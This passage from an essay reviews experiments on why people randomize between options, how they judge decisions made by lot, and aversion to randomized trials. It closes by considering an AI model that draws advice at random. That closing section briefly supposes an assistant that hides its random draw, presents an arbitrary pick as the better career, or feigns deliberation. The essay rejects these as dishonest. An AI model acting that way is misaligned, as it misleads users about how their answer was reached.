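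When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of the students changed an answer at least once. They could have changed their minds or made mistakes, so Agranov and Ortoleva also asked questions three times in a row, after telling the students they would. Even then, 71 per cent gave different answers to the same question, almost always a hard one. Only one round of the whole experiment would count for payment, so a student who chose the first gamble twice and the second once had in effect set up a lottery that favoured the first by two to one.

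Some questions also offered a simulated coin toss for one token, worth five cents, and 29 per cent of the students paid for it at least once. Someone who is indifferent between two gambles, and who values a toss at the average of its results, would never pay for one. Indifference is also a poor explanation for the changed answers. In the repetitions in a row, 38 per cent of the students switched when the two gambles had the same average payout, compared with 48 per cent when the averages differed by 7.25 tokens, as in the example above.

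Agranov and Ortoleva repeated the test with three other groups, asking the same question three times in a row. Half of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology changed their answers when the stakes were ten times higher. So did 34 per cent of 47 students choosing between earlier and later payments, and 42 per cent of 57 choosing how to divide money among three people. The wish to vary one's answers therefore extends beyond gambles, though all these choices concerned modest sums of money.

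A later study allowed for much larger bonuses. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview of the field, describes an experiment in which people chose between a certain sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could set the probability of getting each. On average, they wanted to randomize for every certain sum between $5.30 and $12, so they could be offered a bonus of more than six dollars on the certain sum and still want to randomize.

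This result is very different from Cettolin and Riedl's check with the certain €7.50, where hardly anyone chose chance repeatedly, even though both experiments set a gamble with known odds against a certain sum. How the experimenters offered chance may explain some of the difference, because Cettolin and Riedl labelled their device "I am indifferent between the two urns", while the later experiment asked for a probability. The overview also mentions an experiment by Yudistira Permana that labelled the random option "I am not sure what to choose", and people chose it less than 10 per cent of the time. Figures like 29 or 48 per cent therefore depend heavily on how the experimenter presents the draw, and it would be unwise to treat them as the share of people who want lotteries in general.

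### Being unable to rank without wanting a draw

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, looked for incomparability without using a chance device. They worried that if people got a random option whenever they said they couldn't rank two gambles, some would say so just to get it. So they gave 501 people recruited online four possible answers: the first gamble is better, the second is better, they rank the same, or "I don't know". The gambles paid according to whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. An algorithm then paid each person with a gamble it estimated they would like, based only on their answers other than "I don't know".

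In this experiment, 39 per cent of people said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked two gambles, but this was the answer in only 2 to 3 per cent of all comparisons. People seem to have distinguished not knowing from indifference, since more than 90 per cent ranked the two the same when a gamble was compared with itself. Nielsen and Rigotti admit that someone could manipulate the algorithm, although few participants read how it worked, and most who answered "I don't know" said afterwards that they had meant it.

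The low figure may also miss people who don't realise they have no ranking. When the same people had to choose between the same gambles, 94 per cent reversed at least one preference they had stated. If we count those reversals as signs of incomparability, the share of comparisons that qualify rises from 2 or 3 per cent to 16 per cent. Some reversals must be ordinary mistakes, so 16 per cent is probably too high.

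Giving people the missing facts didn't help much. When Nielsen and Rigotti stated the exact probability of each result, about as many people as before said that they couldn't rank some gambles. They conclude that most of the difficulty comes from people being unsure how much risk they want, and that more information wouldn't help them. An assistant that gives the woman more statistics about cabinetmakers' incomes may not help her either, if she hasn't settled how much an irregular income matters to her. But there is more to find out about a career than about a small bet, and half of another group couldn't rank gambles that the experimenters had deliberately obscured.

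Being unable to rank two options and wanting a lottery between them often go together. Halevy and colleagues worked out limits on what anyone with complete preferences could choose, under a wide range of theories. They found that people whose choices pointed to incomplete preferences were also more likely to randomize deliberately. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* finds weaker support for this link, using an experiment designed to separate the explanations for mixing. Most of the mixing fitted stochastic choice, in which a person's answers vary, and incomplete preferences accounted for only a small proportion. The two results are compatible if people who can't rank options tend to randomize but most randomizing has other causes.

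In the data of *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), incomplete preferences appear together with cyclic ones (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Petersen's repair for agents facing a series of swaps assumes transitive preferences, so it may not protect people who have both.

### Why people might want the coin

Agranov and Ortoleva asked their students why they had changed their answers in the repeated questions. Of those who had changed, 79 per cent said they did so deliberately, and only one person mentioned being indifferent. About 70 per cent of the deliberate group cited hedging, diversification or risk. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". That student may have been confused, since varying the answers can't raise the average payout above that of the better gamble. But students with a lot of training in probability switched just as often,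 so confusion probably doesn't explain all of the switching. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the basic finding and traced randomizing to conflicts between prominent features of the gambles, such as the chances of the best and worst results. The woman's conflict between security and independence is similar.

People may also want to avoid responsibility for a decision. *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018) examined applications to German universities, where students had to submit several rankings at once, of which only one would count. The later overview reports that 14 per cent of the applicants gave inconsistent rankings with no strategic reason to do so. Their choices looked as they would if the applicants had tossed coins, and substantially affected who went where. But nobody observed the applicants tossing coins, and they may have filled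 in the lists carelessly.

The experiments accompanying the German data are better evidence that people want a device to decide. In one, 53 per cent of the participants accepted a free coin toss, while 28 per cent gave different answers when they had to choose twice. In an earlier version of the paper, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) explained such choices by responsibility aversion. On that theory, people should prefer a coin toss to varying their own answers, because they remain responsible for both answers. The higher percentage for the coin toss supports this. However, only 10 to 12 per cent of Agranov and Ortoleva's deliberate group said they wanted to delegate the decision.

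The wish to avoid responsibility may be stronger when someone else will get less. In an experiment by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher that the overview describes, people could keep €7.50 and leave another person nothing, or split the money so that each got €5. About a third preferred to let a coin toss decide. When people chose between money and a mug for themselves, only 6 per cent wanted a coin toss. The woman choosing her own career is closer to this second case, which suggests that few people in her position would ask for a draw. But hardly anyone finds it difficult to choose between money and a mug, so the low figure may mean that most people knew which they wanted.

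Fear of regret seems a weaker explanation for the laboratory results. Agranov and Ortoleva's students learned only their total earnings, so they had little chance to find out what the other gamble would have paid. Cettolin and Riedl also ruled out regret as an explanation of their results. Regret could still matter when people choose careers, since someone who would blame herself for choosing badly might find it easier to blame a coin. But Elster thought tossing a coin could make regret worse, because the person has to admit how close the decision was.

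The students also don't seem to have switched to save effort. When a hard question came up three times in a row, they took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the others, as if they had made a plan and carried it out. Those who varied their answers generally spent as long thinking as those who didn't. A coin would save the woman far more time than it saved them, so we can't infer from this evidence how tempting she would find it after months of deliberation.

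According to the overview, early work found that people who like using chance to choose between gains dislike using it to choose between losses. This may limit the use of lotteries for careers. A coin may appeal to the woman if she thinks of each career as something she might gain, but it may not if she thinks mostly of the one she will have to give up.

### Levitt's coin

All these experiments end when the participants are paid, so they can't show how people fare after letting chance settle something important. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) followed people for longer. The economist Steven Levitt invited visitors to his website to toss a virtual coin if they couldn't make up their minds. The questions ranged from divorce to a new hair colour (*To Change, or Not to Change?*, a 2016 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research). One side of the coin meant making a change and the other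 meant keeping things as they were, but nobody had to follow the result. For important decisions, people whose toss favoured change were more likely to make one, more satisfied with their decisions, and happier six months later than people whose toss favoured staying put.

Levitt also found that people who made a change were much happier than those who didn't, but this comparison alone is weak evidence that the change made them happier. People who leave a job may have had better offers or more confidence to begin with. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on either. With enough tosses, the people told to change and those told to stay should be alike in everything except the instruction, so a later difference in happiness is probably an effect of the instruction.

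An example with invented numbers shows how the coin can also reveal the effect of changing. Suppose 60 per cent of the people told to change do so, against 40 per cent of those told to stay. Six months later, the first group rates its happiness at 6.6 out of 10 and the second at 6.4. The instruction raised average happiness by 0.2 by getting an extra 20 per cent of people to change, so for those people changing was worth

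(6.6 − 6.4)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 1 point.

This holds only for people whose decision the coin could change. It also assumes that nobody changed just to defy the coin, and that the instruction affected happiness only through what people did. The last assumption could fail if being told to change made people more hopeful even when they didn't change anything.

The volunteers chose to take part, which limits whom the results apply to but doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups. Someone who visits a website to toss a coin about quitting a job may already be close to quitting, and people who never considered it could be much worse off if they quit. Missing answers could bias the comparison itself. If people who changed and regretted it were less willing to reply six months later, the group told to change would look happier than it was. Self-reported happiness could also mislead because, as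 Elster noted, people tend to rearrange the arguments after a close decision until their choice looks right, and someone who has just left a marriage has more to justify than someone who stayed.

Even if we accept the result, it shows a benefit from *change*, and Levitt takes it to suggest that people may be too cautious about major decisions. Both groups tossed a coin, so the comparison can't show whether tossing is better than deciding some other way. In the invented example, changing is worth 1 point. If everyone obeyed the coin, half of them would change, and the average gain across the whole group would be half a point. If everyone were advised to change and obeyed, the average gain would be the full point. Undecided people may obey a coin more readily than a person who tells them to quit, but Levitt's comparison doesn't test this.

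The finding is slight evidence against the idea that his volunteers' options were incomparable. If changing usually made them happier, many of them had a reason to change that they had missed or underrated. But happiness after six months is only one consideration, and a change could improve it even if the two lives as a whole were impossible to rank.

Levitt's result can help the woman decide whether to leave her office job, since she may be giving too much weight to what she already has. It doesn't help her choose between N and C, because both would be a change.

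### A coin she can ignore

Some people toss a coin without committing to follow the result. They notice whether the result pleases or disappoints them, and decide accordingly. Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019), in *Catalyzing decisions*, call a coin used this way a catalyst. They suggest that when the coin lands on one option, people more vividly imagine getting that option, which strengthens their feelings about it.

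In a short survey for the paper, 87 per cent of 31 people said they had tossed a coin to make a decision, and 58 per cent said that a toss had made them feel something. Some of this was tension or excitement, but 21 per cent said they had felt happy or sad depending on the result. Jaffé and colleagues then ran two studies, the second with a random aid other than a coin. In both, people who used the aid had stronger feelings than people who decided without one, and in the second they also reported more of a sense of suddenly knowing what they wanted. *How tossing coins can help*, in the University of Basel's magazine Uni Nova, describes experiments in which people put together a five-course meal from appealing dishes. They tossed a coin before each choice, knowing that they didn't have to follow it, and this helped them decide.

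A stronger feeling isn't necessarily an accurate one. The feeling might reveal a preference the woman already had, or the toss might produce the feeling by making her think hard about one career and forget the other. *This outcome feels right!* favours the first explanation, because people's reactions to a toss reflected preferences they had stated earlier. That is reassuring about the method, but people who can state their preferences beforehand need it least. The paper also cites the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people come to react physically to different options before they can say which they prefer. But they learn from repeated wins and losses, and the woman has had no such feedback about careers.

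She can guard against a misleading reaction by imagining the opposite result. If the coin lands on nursing and she is disappointed, she can ask herself how she would feel if it had landed on cabinetmaking. Relief would be evidence that she wants cabinetmaking. If she would be just as disappointed, she is probably reacting to the loss of whichever career is ruled out, and she can't tell from the toss which she wants. A preference that survives this check gives her a basis for choosing under Kay's Backup Permission, even if it doesn't show that one career is better.

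An assistant could use a draw for the same purpose. It could tell the woman that it has no basis for ranking N and C, offer to pick one at random, and ask her how she feels about the result before she acts on it. It should make clear that the result was random, because she might otherwise suppress her disappointment, or feel relieved only because an adviser seemed to agree with her.

A person who uses the draw as a catalyst still makes the decision herself, so the draw doesn't need to be perfectly fair. But she can't also use it as a safeguard against rationalizing, because that safeguard requires her to agree in advance to follow the coin. The assistant should therefore ask which kind of draw she wants before it makes one. If she has promised to obey the result, her disappointment comes too late to be useful, and if she hasn't, she may be tempted to say afterwards that the coin made a decision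 she actually made herself.

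## How people judge decisions and advice given by lot

A woman who tosses her own coin can ignore the result, but a patient may have to accept the result of her doctor's toss. When somebody else decides for us by chance, we may ask whether they were competent as well as whether they were fair.

People have often objected when those in authority decided by coin toss. In 1968 Italy beat the Soviet Union on a coin toss in the semi-final of the European football championship, and the organisers found this so unsatisfactory that penalty kicks replaced the toss. A New York judge was censured for tossing a coin to decide whether a man should spend 20 or 30 days in jail, although his critics didn't complain that the sentence itself was wrong. Keren and Teigen recount both cases, along with a large Swiss survey in which only 26 per cent of people accepted a lottery for deciding where to store nuclear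 waste.

### Who gets the intensive care bed

Keren and Teigen asked whether people would accept a coin toss once they agreed that the reasons were evenly balanced. In their main scenario, an ambulance brings in a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man after a collision that was his fault. Both need intensive care to survive, and the hospital has only one place. One doctor would save the woman because she did nothing wrong, and another would save the man because he has longer to live.

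Some Dutch students judged whether either argument was stronger, while others decided what the hospital should do and could choose to toss a coin. Keren and Teigen then varied the question and the story.

| Decision | Judged the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intensive care: most appropriate action | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care: fairest action | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney for two patients | 53% | 26% |
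| First author of a joint article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or jazz concert | 42% | 52% |

Different students answered the two questions, but we can still work out how many must have resisted the coin. If the two groups in the first row were alike, and everyone who chose the coin thought the arguments equal, then only 17 of every 59 people (about 29 per cent) who saw no stronger argument would have tossed the coin. The other 71 per cent would have chosen somebody to save.

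The gap was small and not statistically significant for the article, and for the evening out slightly more people chose the coin than judged the arguments equal. Chang denies that importance explains why careers call for more thought than dinners, but importance does seem to affect how people feel about deciding by coin. The coin was no more popular in another version of the intensive care case, where the hospital had a modern unit with an 80 per cent survival rate and an old one with a 40 per cent rate, so the loser of the toss might still live.

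People may resist tossing a coin because they hope to find a better reason for choosing. In the ordinary version of the story, 23 per cent chose the coin. The share was 48 per cent when the story stressed that neither doctor would give way, and 40 per cent when a third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea.

Keren and Teigen also tried removing the reasons. They replaced the two victims with two middle-aged women and didn't mention whose fault the accident was. Each student rated both versions. Students who rated the two women first gave the coin an acceptability of 3.0 out of 10, about the same as the 3.3 from students who rated the original pair first. When the two women came second, the coin's rating for them rose to 5.5. When the original pair came second, its rating for them was only 1.7. People apparently didn't appreciate how little reason there was to prefer one woman over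 the other until they had a contrasting case.

This suggests a way to explain a draw, though nobody in the experiment received such an explanation. An assistant could tell the woman that it would rank the better-paid nursing job (N+) above the ordinary one (N) but finds no such reason to rank nursing above cabinetmaking (C). This would show her that it can rank options when it has a reason to.

### How a coin can be both fair and wrong

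The students didn't think the coin favoured anyone. In one experiment, they learned that the doctors had already decided to use chance, and they compared tossing a coin with drawing a name, drawing a room number and leaving the decision to a nurse. They ranked the coin first more often than any other method, both for fairness and for randomness.

They also accepted chance more readily when the question didn't mention a coin. Groups of 36 to 40 people read the intensive care story with different wordings of the last option. Only 30 per cent chose to "toss a coin", but 67 per cent chose to "use a random device" and 78 per cent chose to give both victims an equal chance. In a further group, 67 per cent judged the reasons equal, so abstract wording seems to have removed the reluctance to act on that judgement.

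Keren and Teigen explain these results by separating distributional fairness from procedural fairness. A coin toss is distributionally fair because it gives both victims the same chance. But people also expect a decision about someone's life to rest on reasons, which a coin toss doesn't. This fits Elster's view well, that people want reasons to be the immediate cause of a decision. His view also shows what is odd about the objection, because the doctors in the story *had* considered the reasons and would have tossed the coin only after finding that those reasons couldn't settle the choice.

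Sometimes the law requires a draw. After an 1841 shipwreck, a man stood trial for helping to throw people out of an overcrowded lifeboat. Keren and Teigen note that the judge held the failure to draw lots against him. The people in the boat had equal rights, and someone choosing whom to throw out might have favoured friends or picked the weakest.

Keren and Teigen tested this protective use of chance by making the doctor in the kidney story a distant relative of one patient. The coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5. Keren and Teigen conclude that people see a coin more as a way to prevent injustice than as a way to achieve justice, which resembles Stone's precautionary argument. The other ratings make this less clear, because people didn't insist on the safeguard. They rated the doctor's giving the kidney to his own relative 6.2 and 6.0, almost as high as the 6.4 and 6.5 they gave when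 he knew neither patient. The experiment had only 81 participants, so small differences between these ratings may mean little.

A further experiment, then unpublished, comes closest to the choice between N and C. In it, a doctor who can't decide which of two treatments to give a cancer patient tosses a coin. People disliked this too, though there was no other patient to treat unfairly. They may have thought that the doctor should know more, that he was being callous, or that he should have asked the patient, who would have to live with the side effects. The last objection wouldn't apply if the patient had asked him to toss the coin.

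Some people would rather have someone else toss a coin than decide themselves. Keren and Teigen describe an experiment by Beattie and colleagues about a trustee who must give a dead woman's piano to one of her two daughters. When asked which position they would rather be in, 63 per cent preferred that someone they knew toss a coin, and 29 per cent preferred to decide themselves. A colleague was less willing to toss when one of the two psychologists asked her to settle the order of authors on an article. She first had someone else match the authors to heads and tails, so that she wouldn't be solely responsible for the result.

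### Do people object to chance or to the worse option?

Randomized experiments also use chance to decide how other people are treated. A hospital that doesn't know which of two methods works better can assign patients to them at random and compare the results. Companies call the same thing an A/B test. When Pearson Education tested encouraging messages in its teaching software, some schools got one of two sets of messages and others got none. Critics condemned the test, although nobody seems to have complained about the earlier software, which had no messages. The students who got no messages attempted more problems.

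*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. Participants read that the director would print the precautions on doctors' badges, or put up posters, or assign patients at random to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster. They rated appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the badges 3.9, the posters 4.4 and the random assignment 2.7.

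In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed participants' comments, at most 6 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained about randomization itself. More of them, 18 per cent, complained that nobody had told the patients or asked for their consent. Fewer than 1 per cent made this complaint about a single policy, although the director hadn't asked anyone about that either.

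In another version, set in a walk-in clinic, some doctors prescribe drug A, others prescribe drug B, and patients see whoever is free, so chance affects which drug a patient gets even without an experiment. People still rated the experiment lower, by 0.64 standard deviations. A repeat on another survey platform found a difference of only 0.15 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance.

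Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation for most of these results. Suppose a restaurant serves either a dessert with milk or one with peanuts. If 30 per cent of guests can't have milk and a different 30 per cent can't have peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent. A random choice between them is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if none of them dislikes randomness.

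Meyer and colleagues' own figures show how much this could matter. About 19.4 per cent of participants objected to each of two policies for enrolling employees in retirement plans. If objections to one were unrelated to objections to the other, the share objecting to at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.194)² ≈ 35 per cent.

In fact 37 per cent objected to the experiment, so hardly anyone need have disliked the use of chance.

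Because each participant had rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues couldn't tell which policy each person liked less. They estimated this by pairing ratings from different people, using a new sample of 99 to find out how closely one person's two ratings usually match. Across seven scenarios, the policy a person liked less averaged an estimated 3.44, and the experiment averaged 3.48. They left out the hospital and drug scenarios, which they thought had a different fault. In the hospital scenario, only people who read about the experiment knew that the director could have used both badges and posters, so only they could blame the director for withholding one.

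In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) avoided the need for such estimates by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, all except the one about the design of self-driving cars, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. About 24 per cent of all participants objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy, which the dessert example can't explain. The result also held for genetic testing and retirement plans, two scenarios that Dietvorst and colleagues had also reanalysed, so it doesn't depend only on the disputed hospital and drug stories.

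But opinion was divided, with 44 per cent ranking the experiment worst of the three options and 37 per cent ranking it best. In the walk-in clinic, 59 per cent ranked it best even though its average rating was the lowest. A minority who object strongly can therefore pull down the average rating of a procedure that most people prefer.

Attitudes also depend on whether people think somebody already knows the answer. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28 and 57 per cent rated the randomised trial below both alternatives, and between 6 and 35 per cent rated it above both. The aversion was weakest for trials of COVID drugs and vaccines. Doctors could not be expected to know the best treatment for a new disease yet, so a randomised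 trial was less likely to look like a failure to use their knowledge.

Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis found experiment aversion when they repeated an earlier study closely, but not in six altered versions, and concluded that the effect doesn't generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the altered versions changed too many things at once, including the length of the descriptions and the questions people answered. The failed replications show that the aversion is fragile, but they don't show what makes it disappear.

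### From disapproval to decisions

People can be more willing to choose an experiment than to call it the most moral option. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) tested this with a German programme that helps poor households replace old fridges. The authorities could send every household a letter stressing what it would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside every household's fridge, or run an experiment that assigned each household to one of these methods at random. Of the people who judged the options, 39 per cent called the experiment morally most appropriate. Of the others, who imagined making the decision themselves, 61 per cent chose it.

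Chlond and colleagues then gave 500 people a real choice, with keeping the existing letter as an added option. The researchers would pick one person's answer at random and apply it to 200 households. This time 72 per cent chose the experiment, as did 67 per cent of 75 officials and practitioners in a separate group. Participants might also be invited to a later session, where they could earn money by predicting how well the methods worked. This gave them a personal reason to want the information, but an official who has to run the programme afterwards may have a similar reason.

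The results are weaker evidence of how people judge a simple lottery, because an experiment produces knowledge. If a hospital tests two drugs, later patients can receive the better one. The woman would learn nothing about either career from a draw between N and C, so some of the people who accepted the fridge experiment might reject a draw that only settled a choice. But some people may object to experiments because they don't want to be studied, and they wouldn't have that objection to a lottery.

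Outside surveys, a random draw often decides whether people get something they want or nothing. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa where some of the people who received no money thought the random allocation was unfair. *Characteristics of clinical trials associated with appeal and return on investment* reports that aversion to randomization is a leading reason why patients refuse to join medical trials. But many of these patients prefer the new drug to the alternative, so their refusals are evidence of how people react to the risk of missing out on something they want, and only indirect evidence of how they react to a draw between options they can't rank.

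Officials may avoid chance because they expect the public to dislike it. In *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian government agencies report that it is easier to introduce a programme with uncertain effects on a large scale than to phase it in so that researchers can test it. A politician looks decisive when announcing a programme for everyone, but announcing a test means admitting that nobody yet knows whether the programme will work.

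### Drawing among research proposals

Research funding is a useful test of these ideas because the decisions have real consequences and a draw can be the last step in a long assessment. Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, draw lots when reviewers can't choose between proposals near the funding cutoff.

Suppose 100 researchers apply for 20 grants. The funder supports the best 10 proposals outright, rejects the weakest 70, and draws 10 winners from the 20 in between. Elster warned that different people would apply if they knew a lottery would decide. His warning applies most strongly to a draw among all 100, where everyone has a 20 per cent chance however good their proposal is. With the partial draw, a researcher who improves a rejected proposal enough to reach the middle group raises her chance from zero to 50 per cent, and if she reaches the top group she is certain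 of a grant.

The partial draw still changes incentives near the old cut-off. Under an ordinary ranking, the proposals in places 11 to 20 would all have won, and those in places 21 to 30 would all have lost. In the draw, each has an even chance, so the first group has less reason to apply and the second has more, but no one gains by submitting a careless proposal.

Asking applicants about a draw can show whether they find it legitimate, but it can't settle Elster's question, because the people the lottery discouraged wouldn't be among the applicants. A funder would need to compare who applied, and with what kind of proposal, before and after it introduced the draw. It would also need to compare those changes with changes in a similar scheme without a draw, since applications can change for other reasons.

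Keren and Teigen's results suggest, though they don't show, that losing applicants might resist a draw between proposals with different strengths. Two borderline proposals, say one on medieval trade and another on coral reefs, are more like the old woman and the young man than like the two middle-aged women. Each applicant can point to something the other lacks and ask why the panel didn't count it. It might therefore help if the funder explained how the panel compared the proposals before announcing the result of the draw. The students in the experiments were imagining what a doctor should do, and someone who has just lost a grant may be much less detached.

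### What a user might think of a drawn answer

No one in these experiments judged an AI that told them it had drawn its advice at random, so the rest of this discussion is inferred from studies of doctors, hospital directors and public policies.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes an experiment that assigned 658 people to three conditions to test whether people discount good ethical advice because an algorithm wrote it. In the pilot, people preferred the AI's advice to a human expert's about 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that some users already trust an assistant considerably, but it doesn't show how that trust would change if they learned that the assistant had used a draw.

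Users might judge at least three things about an AI's answer: whether the AI treated the options, or the people behind them, fairly; whether it was competent enough to find a good reason to choose one option if there was one; and whether it cared enough to take their problem seriously. Telling them that it drew lots could improve their opinion on one of these and worsen it on another.

Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant to recommend a cabinetmaker for her new kitchen. If she knows that the assistant's company takes commissions, she may be glad to hear that the assistant chose by lot among ten good workshops. The experiment with the related doctor supports that inference. The workshop owners may also think the method fair. But the customer asked for a good recommendation, and "I chose one at random" might sound as though the assistant hadn't bothered to compare them. It would help if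 the assistant first said that it had checked the prices and previous work of thirty workshops, and that ten met her requirements.

However, the draw doesn't make the whole answer fair, because the company could have favoured paying businesses when it compiled the list of thirty. If the assistant mentions only the fair draw, the customer could trust the company's impartiality more than she should.

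A draw would add little fairness to the woman's choice between N and C, since nobody has a claim to be chosen. The cancer patient's story suggests that she might still dislike a draw she hadn't asked for. She could also think the assistant less competent because it couldn't rank the careers. If there was no ranking to find, she would be expecting too much of it, but she'd be right not to treat the drawn answer, "nursing", as expert advice. It would be a pity if she also stopped trusting its information about entry requirements or wages, because a random choice between the careers is no reason to doubt it.

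Whether she thinks the assistant cares probably depends on who suggested the draw. After months of worry, an unexpected coin toss could seem flippant. If she had said "Just choose one for me", the same toss would respect her request, and the piano example suggests that she might even be relieved. The assistant is more likely to help if it first asks what she has considered, but it shouldn't pretend to deliberate further just to seem caring, since that pretence would be one of Elster's rituals of reason.

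Hiding the draw might protect the assistant's reputation for a while. If it draws independently each time she asks, two answers will disagree half the time. With three answers, the chance that at least two disagree rises to

1 − (½)³ − (½)³ = 75 per cent.

She may then decide that the assistant is unreliable, and if it presented each answer as the better career, she'd also have reason to think it dishonest. She could discover the difference even sooner if a friend asked the same question. The assistant could explain in advance that it chooses by lot, which would account for the different answers but might make the first one less persuasive. Repeating a stored answer would remove the visible inconsistency, but the answer would be just as arbitrary.

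The wording of the disclosure is also a problem. The difference between 30 per cent for a coin and 67 per cent for a random device suggests that a company could make draws more acceptable by describing them abstractly. "We give every option an equal opportunity" might be more popular still, but a user could read it without realising that her answer was picked at random. A plainer sentence, such as "I found no reason to prefer either, so a random number generator chose nursing", might be less popular but help more users understand how the answer was chosen.

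A shuffled list should meet less resistance, because the reader still makes the choice. The studies of browser choice screens measured which browsers people chose and used, not what they thought of the random order. Telling readers that the order is random might correct the false impression that it reflects merit, without making the assistant seem less competent, as long as its descriptions are good. But readers could also overlook the notice and take the first option anyway.

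An experiment could test these inferences by giving three groups the answer "nursing" with different explanations. The first group would read that nursing suits them better, the second that the assistant found no reason to prefer either career and picked nursing, and the third that it found no reason and drew lots. A fourth group would get no recommendation and be asked to choose for themselves. The experimenters should ask about fairness, competence and care separately, and show each person only one version, because comparison changed the ratings so much in Keren and Teigen's work. They should also record whether people follow the answer and consult the assistant again, since people in the fridge study chose an experiment more often than they approved of it. Some participants could repeat their question and receive "cabinetmaking", to test whether those who knew about the draw lose less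 trust than those who didn't.
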